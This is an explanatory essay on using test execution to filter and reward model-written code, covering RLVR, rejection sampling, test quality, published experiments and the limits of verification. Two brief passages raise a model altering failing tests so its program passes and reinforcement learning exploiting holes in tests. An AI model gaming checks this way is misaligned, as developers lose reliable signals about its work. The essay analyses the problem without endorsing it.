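# Why code is treated as cheaply verifiable for synthetic training data

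## The argument for code as cheap training data

Large language models learn from text, and until recently people wrote nearly all of it. Synthetic training data are examples written by a model instead. To make them, a developer asks a model for many answers to a task, keeps the good ones, and trains the same model or another one on those. Telling good answers from bad ones is hard. Someone has to spend time reading an essay to judge it, and two readers may well disagree. A computer program seems easier to judge, because the developer can run it and see whether it works.

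Developers use this shortcut to filter samples before training. They also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert explains that developers used to score answers with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences, but that for code and mathematics a simple function that checks the answer can replace it. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the automatic check is called the verifier. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests.

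### Why developers wanted data that a machine could check

The idea became more pressing once developers worried about running out of human text. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined what might stop the computing power used in the largest training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion after removing duplicates, roughly thirty times as much. Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, so thirty times the data supports roughly 900 times the computing power, slightly less than the 1,024-fold increase that five years of fourfold growth would produce. Epoch therefore expected a "data wall" for text in about five years.

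Epoch took synthetic data seriously as a way past the data shortage mainly because checking an output is often easier than producing it. Its clearest example was code, where a developer can see whether a program passes its unit tests (small tests that each check one piece of behaviour). A developer could then use computing power to produce data by generating many candidates, checking them all and keeping the good ones. On one rough and admittedly speculative estimate, generating a full synthetic dataset would take about as much computing as the training run that used it. Epoch also warned that when the check is imperfect, quality might stop improving however much computing a developer uses. It left synthetic data out of its projections because the evidence was mixed.

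Developers have since built such data on a large scale, though more to supplement human text than to replace it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes about 800,000 synthetic, machine-checkable software tasks that the team made for a coding model at the Chinese company Alibaba. Natural data still made up most of the mix in the stage where the model gained most of its knowledge of code, and the team aimed to use only as much synthetic data as it needed.

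### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer can run a program.
2. Running the program shows whether it is correct.
3. A run costs almost nothing.
4. So developers can discard wrong samples and reward right ones without paying people to label them.

The Qwen Team argues that most coding tasks suit reinforcement learning, not only the competition puzzles that earlier work concentrated on, because running code against unit tests verifies correctness directly and provides "a reliable and scalable learning signal". Unit tests are not enough for web pages, which can work and still look broken, so the team opened each sample in a browser and had a model that can read images judge the layout from screenshots.

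A computer can easily run a self-contained function, but a file from a large project may need particular libraries, settings and a database before it runs, and somebody has to assemble these. Once they are in place, the runs scale very well. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about the field, quotes the Qwen developers on an earlier model, Qwen3-Coder, for which they built a system that could run 20,000 separate environments in parallel.

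The argument is weakest in its claim that running a program shows whether it is correct, because running it only shows what it does. Somebody has to say what it should do, in practice by writing tests. The method therefore still depends on human judgement, but a person exercises it only once, when writing the tests. The developer can then run those tests on as many attempts as they like.

Tests save money because they can be reused for every attempt at a task. Suppose a set of tests costs *C* to write and *r* to run once, and a human review of one attempt costs *h*. Judging *N* attempts costs *C + Nr* with tests and *Nh* by hand, so tests are cheaper when *N* is greater than *C / (h − r)*. If the tests take an engineer an hour to write, a review takes five minutes and a run is almost free, tests become cheaper after twelve attempts. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same few problems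 hundreds or thousands of times, so *N* is usually far above twelve in training. But an error in the tests can affect every attempt at that task, while a reviewer who misjudges one attempt spoils only one label.

Some developers also try to make *C* small. The Qwen Team had models write several candidate tests for each task and, without human annotation, kept the ones that independently generated solutions agreed on most. But if most of the solutions misread the task in the same way, the surviving tests will contain that misreading. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see the growth of RLVR for code as limited by the availability and reliability of good test cases. They propose scoring programs with a learned model that never runs them. Both groups can be right, since running tests may scale easily even when getting trustworthy ones does not.

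### Verifier's law and Karpathy's three conditions

Code is the standard example of a broader claim about which tasks AI will master first. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His model case is a puzzle such as sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check.

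Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely, which he calls low noise.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A test suite is very fast and can easily run many checks at once. It is less good at ranking programs, because each one either passes or fails, although Wei points out that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. How noisy the results are depends entirely on how good the tests are.

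The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but also that benchmarks which are hard to verify struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly use benchmarks that are easy to verify, the record of solved benchmarks is little help in comparing progress on tasks that are hard to verify. Wei also gives no scale for either quantity, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

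He writes that checking code by reading it is tedious, and that checking becomes quick only if you already have test cases with ample coverage, as LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, does. He calls this front-loading, because somebody does the work in advance to make each later check easy. For some data-processing programs, he thinks following and verifying another person's code takes as long as writing it yourself.

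Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in his November 2025 post *Verifiability*. He argues that hand-written programs automate what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify, because training searches for whatever scores well against an objective. In his account, a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

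Programming easily meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, but they may be too easy to meet. An environment is rewardable as soon as an automated process gives out rewards, and none of the conditions requires those rewards to go to the right attempts. Wei's low-noise property does, so a careless set of tests can satisfy Karpathy's conditions and still fail Wei's. Karpathy's contrast between specifying and verifying is also less sharp for code than it first appears, because a test that verifies a program automatically must already specify at least part of what the program should do.

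Karpathy has since added a second factor, in a post of April 2026 that Willison reproduces. He attributes the great improvement in coding models partly to rewards that a machine can verify ("unit tests passed yes or no") and partly to money, because business customers value these skills and the largest share of a lab's staff therefore works on them. He made the same point on 20 April at *AI Ascent 2026*, an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he explains the uneven abilities of models by some combination of a task being verifiable and labs caring about it. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, although chess had been just as easy to verify before, and he attributes the improvement to OpenAI's decision to include a large amount of chess data.

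The rapid progress of coding models doesn't by itself show that easy verification caused it, because labs also put more effort into code than into most other subjects. Karpathy now treats verifiability as a matter of degree. He suggests that even writing could become verifiable to some extent, with a panel of language models as judges.

### One function and three tests

A very small task is enough to show where the argument holds and where it slips. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function, `median(xs)`, that returns the median of a list of numbers. That request is the *specification*, a statement of what the program must do. (A specification can also take the form of tests or of formal logic.) The developer then writes a *test suite*, a set of checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with the expected result:

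```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

To check that the tests work, the developer runs them on a *reference solution*, a program they already accept as correct. The reference solution here passes the tests. It sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length.

Running a model's attempt produces execution feedback: error messages, outputs, and a record of which tests passed. Under the common rule that Lambert describes, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. The tests compare only results, so a program that finds the median by a different method also earns the reward. Lambert recalls that the group that coined the term RLVR originally meant to refer to "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable"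 fits code better because a checker can accept many correct programs, whereas a mathematics problem often has a single answer to match.

One attempt looks like this:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

This function computes the mean rather than the median. The mean of 5 is 5, the mean of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, and the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so it passes all three tests and earns the full reward. But given 1, 2 and 9, it returns 4, while the median is 2. A wrong program that the tests accept is a *false positive*. The model may have confused two kinds of average without trying to trick anyone, and training on this result would strengthen the confusion. A fourth test using 1, 2 and 9 would catch this mistake.

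Another attempt is harder to judge:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]
```

This program sorts the list and returns the middle number, choosing the lower of the two when the length is even. That convention is useful when the median must be a number in the data, and Python's standard library provides it as `median_low`. But for 1, 2, 3 and 4 the program returns 2 and the test requires 2.5, so the reward is 0.

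A *false negative* is a correct program that the tests reject. The specification omits what to do with a list of even length, so whether this program is a false negative depends on the *intended behaviour*, meaning what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. If they wanted a number from the data, the program is right and the third test is wrong. If they wanted the usual average, the program is wrong, but nobody told the model to use the average. A majority vote among generated solutions would probably favour the average because it is the more familiar convention, and the developer might never notice that there had been a choice.

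A computer can check almost instantly whether a program passes its tests. Running the program, however many times, doesn't show whether the tests and the specification express what the developer wanted. Karpathy describes an example from MenuGen, his app that illustrates restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service, and his coding agent matched purchases to accounts by email address. A test in which the customer used the same address for both would pass, but a real customer with two addresses could pay and never receive the credits. The app needed a persistent user ID, and a test would catch its absence only if somebody had already thought of a customer with two addresses.

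## Filtering model-written code by running it

Researchers call it rejection sampling when developers use tests to filter a model's solutions before training. It usually goes like this:

1. Write or collect programming problems.
2. Ask a model, usually a strong one known as the teacher, for several solutions to each problem.
3. Get tests for each problem.
4. Run every solution in a container, an isolated environment with the right libraries installed, where a faulty program can't damage anything else.
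5. Keep the solutions that pass a large enough share of their tests.
6. Fine-tune a model on them, which means continuing its training so that it learns to produce similar answers.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, write the fifth step as a rule. The developer keeps a solution *s* when *V(s)* ≥ τ, where *V(s)* is the share of its tests that *s* passes. The threshold τ (tau) is usually 1, so a single failed test rules a solution out. In the `median` example, the program that returned the lower middle number passed two of three tests, so it would meet a threshold of 0.6 but not 1. The program that computed the mean passed all three, so no threshold would remove it.

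### The pipeline in practice

Meta used this method in 2024 to produce about a million dialogues for training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its smaller models improved a lot when they trained on code from a larger one, but training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own code didn't help and could even make it worse. The team therefore added execution feedback. To get problems on many topics, they asked the model to write problems inspired by random snippets of code. The model then wrote a solution, and a parser and a linter (a tool that finds likely mistakes without running the code) checked it. The model also wrote unit tests, which the team ran with the solution in a container. When a solution failed, the team gave the model the error messages and asked it to try again. Only dialogues that passed every check became training data.

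About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction, which Meta takes as a sign that the model learned from the feedback. But after a failed test, the model could either fix the program or change the test so that the program passed, so we can't tell from the 20% alone how many programs improved.

More recent pipelines often use different models to write the solutions and the tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took up to 16 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and filtered them with test cases from GPT-4.1. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved problems from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. After rejection sampling, 1.2 million reasoning traces (solutions together with the thinking that led to them) remained in Python and another million in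 C++.

Developers also filter the work of agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. They keep or discard each trajectory, the record of everything the agent did, as a whole. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers ran the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks using three different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. They kept only the trajectories whose results passed every unit test, which left 40,820, or about a quarter if each harness ran each task once. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a looser rule, which keeps trajectories with a reward above 0.5. The developers then check for other problems, such as endless loops and attempts to get information from outside the task, and a language model reviews the doubtful cases.

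Some developers filter code without running the tests. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model predicts whether a trajectory has solved the task, so the developers don't have to manage containers. For the repair data in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers measured how closely a model's patch resembled the accepted one. This is quick, but a patch that fixes the bug in a different way may score badly, and accepting such patches was one of the main reasons to run code.

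### Where the tests come from

Programming contests are the most convenient source of tests, because the organisers have already written them to judge human entrants and have stated the input and output formats precisely. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used CodeContests, a collection that adds extra tests derived from known solutions, 192.7 per problem on average. The NVIDIA team ran no more than 50 tests per problem to save compute. Contest problems are limited in number, and the team had 28,904 after merging several public collections and removing exact duplicates. They also cover only a small part of what programmers do.

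For ordinary software, model developers can build tasks from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. A pull request often contains both a fix and tests for it. The developers run the tests on the project before and after the change and keep those that fail before and pass after. A model then gets the old version of the project and a description of the problem, and its patch counts as correct if those tests pass. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, used tasks derived from real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests on the code-hosting site). Tests from pull requests reflect what people who know the project cared about, but those people wrote them to check their own fix, not every possible one.

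Good issue descriptions are scarcer than good tests, so a model can write the descriptions instead. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E-Gym, a training set that pairs such descriptions with tests that fail before a change and pass after it. A model fine-tuned on the resulting trajectories solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, which was 13.8 percentage points more than a model of the same size achieved with an earlier training set, SWE-Gym. With this method, though, a model also writes part of the specification, and it can leave out something that the tests check.

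Another method is to break working code on purpose. A developer takes a project whose tests pass, inserts a bug that makes at least one test fail, and asks a model to repair it. Nobody has to write new tests, and the original code serves as the reference solution. But the method can only use bugs that make existing tests fail, so the model gets no practice with untested parts of the project. The inserted bugs may also be quite unlike the mistakes programmers make.

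Finally, a model can write the tests. This works for any problem, including one that a model has just invented, but the model may misunderstand the problem or work out the wrong expected output. If a reference solution exists, a developer can run it to get the right outputs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes this step and a second one that removes tests that faulty programs also pass. For one problem, 248 tests remained. The program that checked the inputs had missed a condition, so some tests used inputs that the problem doesn't allow, and correct answers failed them.

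A simpler precaution is to run the tests several times. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) ran each of 7,554 Rust programs against its tests ten times and dropped the 43 that failed at least once. This removes tests whose results vary from run to run, but not tests that are wrong in the same way every time.

Developers can also delete model-written tests that reject programs known to be correct. However, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which, on some problems, deleting these tests let some incorrect programs pass along with the correct ones.

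### How much of the kept data is correct

Two rates describe how well a set of tests works as a filter. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a teacher writes *N* programs and a share *a* of them is correct. Then *a*·TPR·*N* correct programs pass, and so do (1 − *a*)·FPR·*N* wrong ones. To get the purity of the kept data, meaning the share of it that is correct, divide the correct programs that passed by all the programs that passed. The *N* cancels:

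purity = *a*·TPR / (*a*·TPR + (1 − *a*)·FPR)

Suppose a set of tests accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If the teacher writes 2,000 solutions to problems that it gets right half the time, 950 correct programs and 100 wrong ones pass, so about 90% of the kept data is correct. On harder problems, which the teacher gets right one time in twenty, only 100 of the 2,000 solutions are correct, and 95 of these pass. But 190 of the 1,900 wrong solutions pass too, so only a third of the kept data is correct, even though the tests are as accurate as before. The same problem occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be wrong even if the test is good.

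| Correct before filtering | Purity if 10% of wrong programs pass | Purity if 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |

(The tests accept 95% of correct programs throughout.)

Developers often respond to a hard problem by sampling more solutions until one passes. This produces more data but not purer data, because the number of samples cancels out of the formula for purity. If the teacher is right one time in twenty, the first solution to pass is wrong two times out of three. To get back to 90% purity on these problems, the tests could accept only about 0.6% of wrong programs. Hard problems may also have more edge cases for tests to miss, which would raise the false positive rate.

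Filtering also shifts the data toward easier problems. If the developer starts with 2,000 solutions to easier problems and 2,000 to harder ones, and 1,050 of the easier and 285 of the harder pass the filter, the share of hard problems falls from a half to about a fifth. Better tests reduce that share further. A perfect filter would keep 1,000 solutions to easy problems and 100 to hard ones, so hard problems would make up only 9% of the data. Every solution would be correct, but the model would get very little practice on hard problems.

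### The Cohere experiments

Gureja and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tested how these choices affect the model that trains on the data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model many times, each time on 70,000 synthetic examples filtered in a different way. DeepSeek-V3 normally wrote the problems, solutions and tests. Every training set also contained 70,000 examples of public contest data and a small share of material that wasn't code. The team repeated each run with three random seeds and reported the average pass@1 across six benchmarks. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt.

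They began with the quality of the tests, which they varied by changing the prompt:

- With "minimal" prompting, the test writer saw only the problem.
- With "structured" prompting, it also saw a solution and the minimal tests, and had to add edge cases.
- With "contrastive" prompting, it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that would make them fail.

A solution had to pass every test. The model trained on solutions filtered with structured tests scored about 3 points higher than the one trained on solutions filtered with minimal tests. Contrastive tests added about 1 more point, which put the model 7 points above the base model without fine-tuning. A separate model rated the structured tests as more challenging than the minimal ones on 92 of 100 problems. However, the structured prompt asked for about eight tests and the minimal prompt for at least three, so there were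 also more structured tests.

The number of tests had a less regular effect. When the team kept the prompt fixed and required solutions to pass two tests instead of one, the score rose by 3 points. With three and four tests it fell again. The team had another model rate the difficulty of the remaining problems and found that the stricter filters had disproportionately removed hard ones. Faulty tests would contribute to this. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs, independently of the others, four tests together reject 19%. But faulty tests can't fully explain the drop, because the structured suites contained more than four tests and still gave better models. Gureja and colleagues conclude that what the tests examine matters more than how many there are, which seems right, though their experiments don't fully separate the two.

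Problem difficulty mattered more than either. In one comparison, one training set had 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and the other had 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher, even though some of the training solutions had failed tests because the team had lowered the threshold to 0.6 to find enough examples.

The team then varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1. In most programming languages, a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 gave better results than requiring every test to pass. The effect depended on the tests. On LBPP, one of the harder benchmarks, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 raised the score by about 1 point with structured tests and by less with contrastive ones. With minimal tests, the score dropped by half a point. This may be because a program that passes six of eight demanding tests is often nearly right, while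 one that passes two of three simple tests may be badly wrong.

The experiment also included filters that didn't run any code. When GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as the judge and simply picked the solution that looked correct, the trained model did about as well as with structured tests and better than with minimal ones. The judges chose quite different data, and each agreed with the structured tests on only about a third of it. These results count against the claim that execution gives code a special advantage, since at least in this experiment, having a good model read the program worked better than running weak tests.

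To check how reliable the synthetic tests were, the team gave human programmers 300 Python examples, 200 that had passed minimal tests and 100 that had failed. Excluding cases where they were unsure, the programmers judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed tests written by the junior programmers. Some of these programs may still be wrong, because people's tests miss things too, but the filter had probably discarded a lot of good code. The verdicts of the synthetic and expert tests had a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa between the junior and senior programmers was 0.77.

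Because the tests were this poor, the team checked whether correctness matters for training at all. They collected two solutions to each problem, one that did well on the tests (passing 85% on average) and one that did badly (5%). A model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher than one trained on the worse ones, and differences in difficulty can't explain the gap because the problems were the same. The experiment covers only problems for which the teacher produced both kinds of solution, so it leaves out many of the hardest. In another comparison on fixed problems, a model trained on synthetic solutions scored within about 1 point of one trained on human solutions.

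### When filtering doesn't help

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open training data for reasoning models. They started with 45,000 questions and answers and had GPT-4o-mini write one unit test for each answer that contained Python. They then fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 examples with the failing Python answers removed, and another on 16,000 picked at random. The model trained on filtered data scored slightly lower on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the scores were 36.0 with filtering and 38.5 without. The gaps are small and come without error estimates, so they don't establish that filtering did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

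Weak tests are probably part of the explanation. A single test written by a small model filters poorly, and requiring a second one was enough to raise Cohere's score by 3 points. Suppose a test accepts 95% of correct programs but also half of the wrong ones. Filtering with it would raise a dataset from 50% correct to only about 66%. Discarding useful hard problems in the process could easily cancel that gain.

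Better tests don't remove the problem, however. Ahmad and colleagues filtered solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 using the contest tests of CodeContests. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on three sets of data:

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Solutions that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
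| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

The model trained on wrong solutions beat the model trained on the same number of correct ones by more than 5 points on LiveCodeBench. The researchers found that the failed solutions belonged to harder problems. This doesn't contradict Cohere's finding that correct solutions are better, because Cohere compared solutions to the same problems. When the problems differ, a wrong answer to a hard one can be more useful for training than a correct answer to an easy one. The same effect may well explain the OpenThoughts result, although Guha and colleagues didn't check the difficulty of what their test removed.

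A model can learn from a wrong answer because the examples in both studies contain long stretches of reasoning, most of which can be sound even if the final program has a bug. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label every step of 10,000 coding-agent trajectories, half of which had solved their task. It marked only 7.1% of the steps in the failed trajectories as harmful, against 4.1% in the successful ones. The labels are rough, since Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps that people had marked in a small sample. Still, filtering on the final result alone discards a lot of reasonable work.

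In this case, filtering helped. A model trained on all 10,000 trajectories solved 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on only the successful half solved 30.9%. Keeping the failed trajectories but not training on their harmful steps raised the score to 32.2%. Surprisingly, models trained only on failed trajectories solved about 28%, compared with 7% for the same model without this training. Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and filtering by tests added a couple of percentage points.

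Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found none that beat training on all of them, so they left verification out of their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. The unfiltered data had the advantage of containing twice as many examples, but a developer who filters does lose those examples. The result may not generalise. In an earlier version of their dataset, verification lowered the average code score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.2 to 21.8 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 43.8 to 45.8. Most of that earlier dataset was mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about code.

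In 2024, Meta used an earlier Llama model to judge some of its coding data and kept only responses with full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the judge had removed too many of the challenging prompts. The team solved this by revising the responses to the hardest prompts until they passed, which kept the data difficult and improved the answers. Revising responses takes more work than deleting the ones that fail, and it requires a model that can fix its mistakes.

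In the studies where filtering added little, the model being trained was also weaker than the one that wrote the solutions. A weaker model can learn a lot even from a stronger model's failed attempts. A model that trains on its own output has no stronger model to learn from, so the tests may be its main source of new information about which attempts were good. Meta's results fit this explanation. Its smaller models improved when trained on a larger model's code, but its largest model gained nothing from its own code until the team added execution feedback. Meta didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the tests, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, filtering by execution matters most to the developers of the strongest models. They also work on the hardest problems, where the same tests let through the largest share of wrong programs.

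## Whether checking code is easier than writing it

Filtering model-written code by running it is useful only if recognising a correct program is easier than writing one. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. When the gap is wide, a developer can get good data from a mediocre model by generating many programs and keeping those that pass, but a narrow gap requires a checker almost as capable as the model the developer wants to train.

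Checking code is plainly easy only when it means running tests that already exist, which is usually quick. Writing tests that accept correct programs and reject wrong ones is much harder, because the writer has to understand the task and think of inputs on which a plausible program would fail. Showing that a program is correct on every input is often harder than writing the program.

One example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mixes these jobs. Wei writes that a team of engineers takes many years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but that verifying the site works properly takes very little time. A visitor can see whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or would survive the loss of a data centre, and the engineers spent part of those years working on both.

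Even running tests can be slow. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training coding agents, where tests may have to start up a large project. A faster computer can reduce that time, but it doesn't help with deciding which tests to write.

### Testing every input

Consider a Java function that returns the average of two 32-bit integers:

```java
static int average(int a, int b) {
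    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

It works for small numbers. But a 32-bit integer can't be larger than 2,147,483,647, and a sum above that limit wraps around to a negative number. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the function returns −147,483,648.

Each argument can take 2³² values, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 quintillion. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A million such computers could finish in about five hours. But if the function took a third integer, they would need 2.5 million years. The `median` function from earlier accepts lists of any length, so nobody could try all its inputs.

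Developers therefore test a sample, and how much they learn depends on how they choose it. A quarter of all pairs trigger the overflow, so a handful of random tests would probably expose it, but the small numbers a person would naturally write down never would. Random tests would almost never find a bug that affects only one pair. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random tests all pass, a developer can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than 3/*n* of its inputs. Under this rule, about 55 billion pairs could still fail after a billion passes.

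The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing v. informal reasoning* objects to concluding from this that informal reasoning about a program is more important than testing it. The objection seems fair, since passing a billion random tests is good evidence that a function will work in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence that the function is secure, because an attacker needs only one bad input and will search for it.

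A computer can generate billions of test inputs, but testing also requires a correct output to compare each result with. Software engineers call whatever supplies the correct output an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. For `average`, the developer can repeat the addition with 64-bit integers, which are large enough to hold the sum. They must still decide whether the average of 1 and 2 should be 1 or 2, because the function can return only whole numbers. A program that simulates something nobody has measured may have no independent source of correct outputs.

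### What complexity theory implies

The belief that checking is easier comes in large part from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. Roughly, a problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

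Examples from NP are weaker evidence that code is easy to check than they seem. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. Programming also doesn't fit the definition of NP well. Someone checking a proposed pair of prime factors only has to multiply them. Checking that a program is correct requires showing that it gives the right output for every input, and the program's text doesn't include a short proof of that.

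The analogy fits much better when the claim is that a program is *wrong*. Anyone who doubts that `average` has a bug can run it with 2,000,000,000 as both arguments. Tests are therefore very good at confirming a known bug, but passing them doesn't show that they include the inputs that would expose an unknown one. For some programs, a formal proof of correctness can serve the same purpose as the factors, but someone has to write the proof and state precisely what it should prove.

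Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single checking procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it returns the median of every list. The same limit applies to any other property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others lack it.

The reason is easiest to see from an example. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for median functions and wanted to know whether some other program, `P`, ever halts. They could write this:

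```python
def candidate(xs):
    P()                  # might run forever
    return median(xs)    # a correct median function
```

`candidate` is a correct median function if `P` halts, but never returns anything if `P` runs forever. Checking whether `candidate` is correct would therefore determine whether `P` halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. Deciding whether a program halts on *all* its inputs is a harder version of the same problem. *Can we know the Whole Truth?* (Panigrahy, 2010) describes how proving that a program always halts can involve a series of axiomatic theories, each built on the earlier ones.

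Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it matters less to developers than it might seem, because a checker can still handle most of the programs it is given and return "unknown" for the rest. When a task has finitely many inputs and a time limit, a computer can in principle test every input. The only obstacle to testing `average` completely is the amount of computation required.

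*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites Rice's theorem to support its view that developers can't realistically aim for a perfect verifier. It also makes the stronger claim that the old asymmetry, in which checking code was easier than writing it, is reversing for coding agents, because models now produce complex candidate solutions easily and reliable verification has become the harder part. Rice's theorem can't explain such a reversal, since it was just as true when models could barely write a function. The paper explains the difficulty of verification by pointing out that people often can't say everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong, and that such programs are hard to predict. As models take on larger tasks, people leave more of what they want unsaid, so there is more that tests can fail to cover.

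### Wentworth's counterexample

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), rejects the idea that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. He thinks Christiano regards verifying solutions as generally easy, which would imply that people can delegate work to others and judge the results.

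The counterexample works because the writer can choose one obvious program, while the checker has to handle any program. A good reply is that someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't clearly halt. Delegation often works this way. Reviewing a scientific paper takes much less time than writing it, and a reviewer who can't follow the argument can ask the author to explain.

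Reviewing code is easier than writing it partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Checking becomes much harder when the checker must catch every flaw, especially if someone has designed the code to deceive them. The checker then has to search all of the code for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody points it out, so a second checker who looks for flaws can help a lot.

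How well each side of this argument applies to training depends on how the developer uses the tests. The reply to Wentworth applies fairly well when the tests are used to filter solutions. The teacher model usually writes its solutions without searching for weaknesses in the tests. The developer also has plenty of solutions and can discard the doubtful ones, though this loses some hard problems. Accidental mistakes can still get through.

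Wentworth's side is stronger in reinforcement learning. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, including programs that scored well because of a hole in the tests. Over thousands of attempts, this amounts to a search for holes, even without any intent to find them. For this reason, the Qwen Team expects the gap between what tests measure and what people want to grow during training, and concludes that developers must keep improving the verifier as the model improves. Tests that are good enough to filter a dataset could therefore still be a poor reward.

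### Where the gap comes from

Some programming tasks are much easier to check than to solve, usually because the person who set up the check knew something the solver doesn't.

When a slow program already solves a problem, a developer can test a faster one by running both on thousands of small random inputs and comparing the results. This solves the oracle problem for inputs the slow program can handle, but somebody has to write the slow program first. If they misunderstood the problem, a fast program with the same misunderstanding will pass. The slow program also takes too long to check very large inputs, on which the fast one might run out of memory or overflow.

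A model developer who inserts a bug into working code knows where it is and has the original program, while the model that must repair it has neither advantage. Tests from an existing project give the developer a similar advantage, because the project's maintainers spent years discovering what could go wrong. In both cases, the developer can check the model's work with little effort because other people already wrote the working code or the tests.

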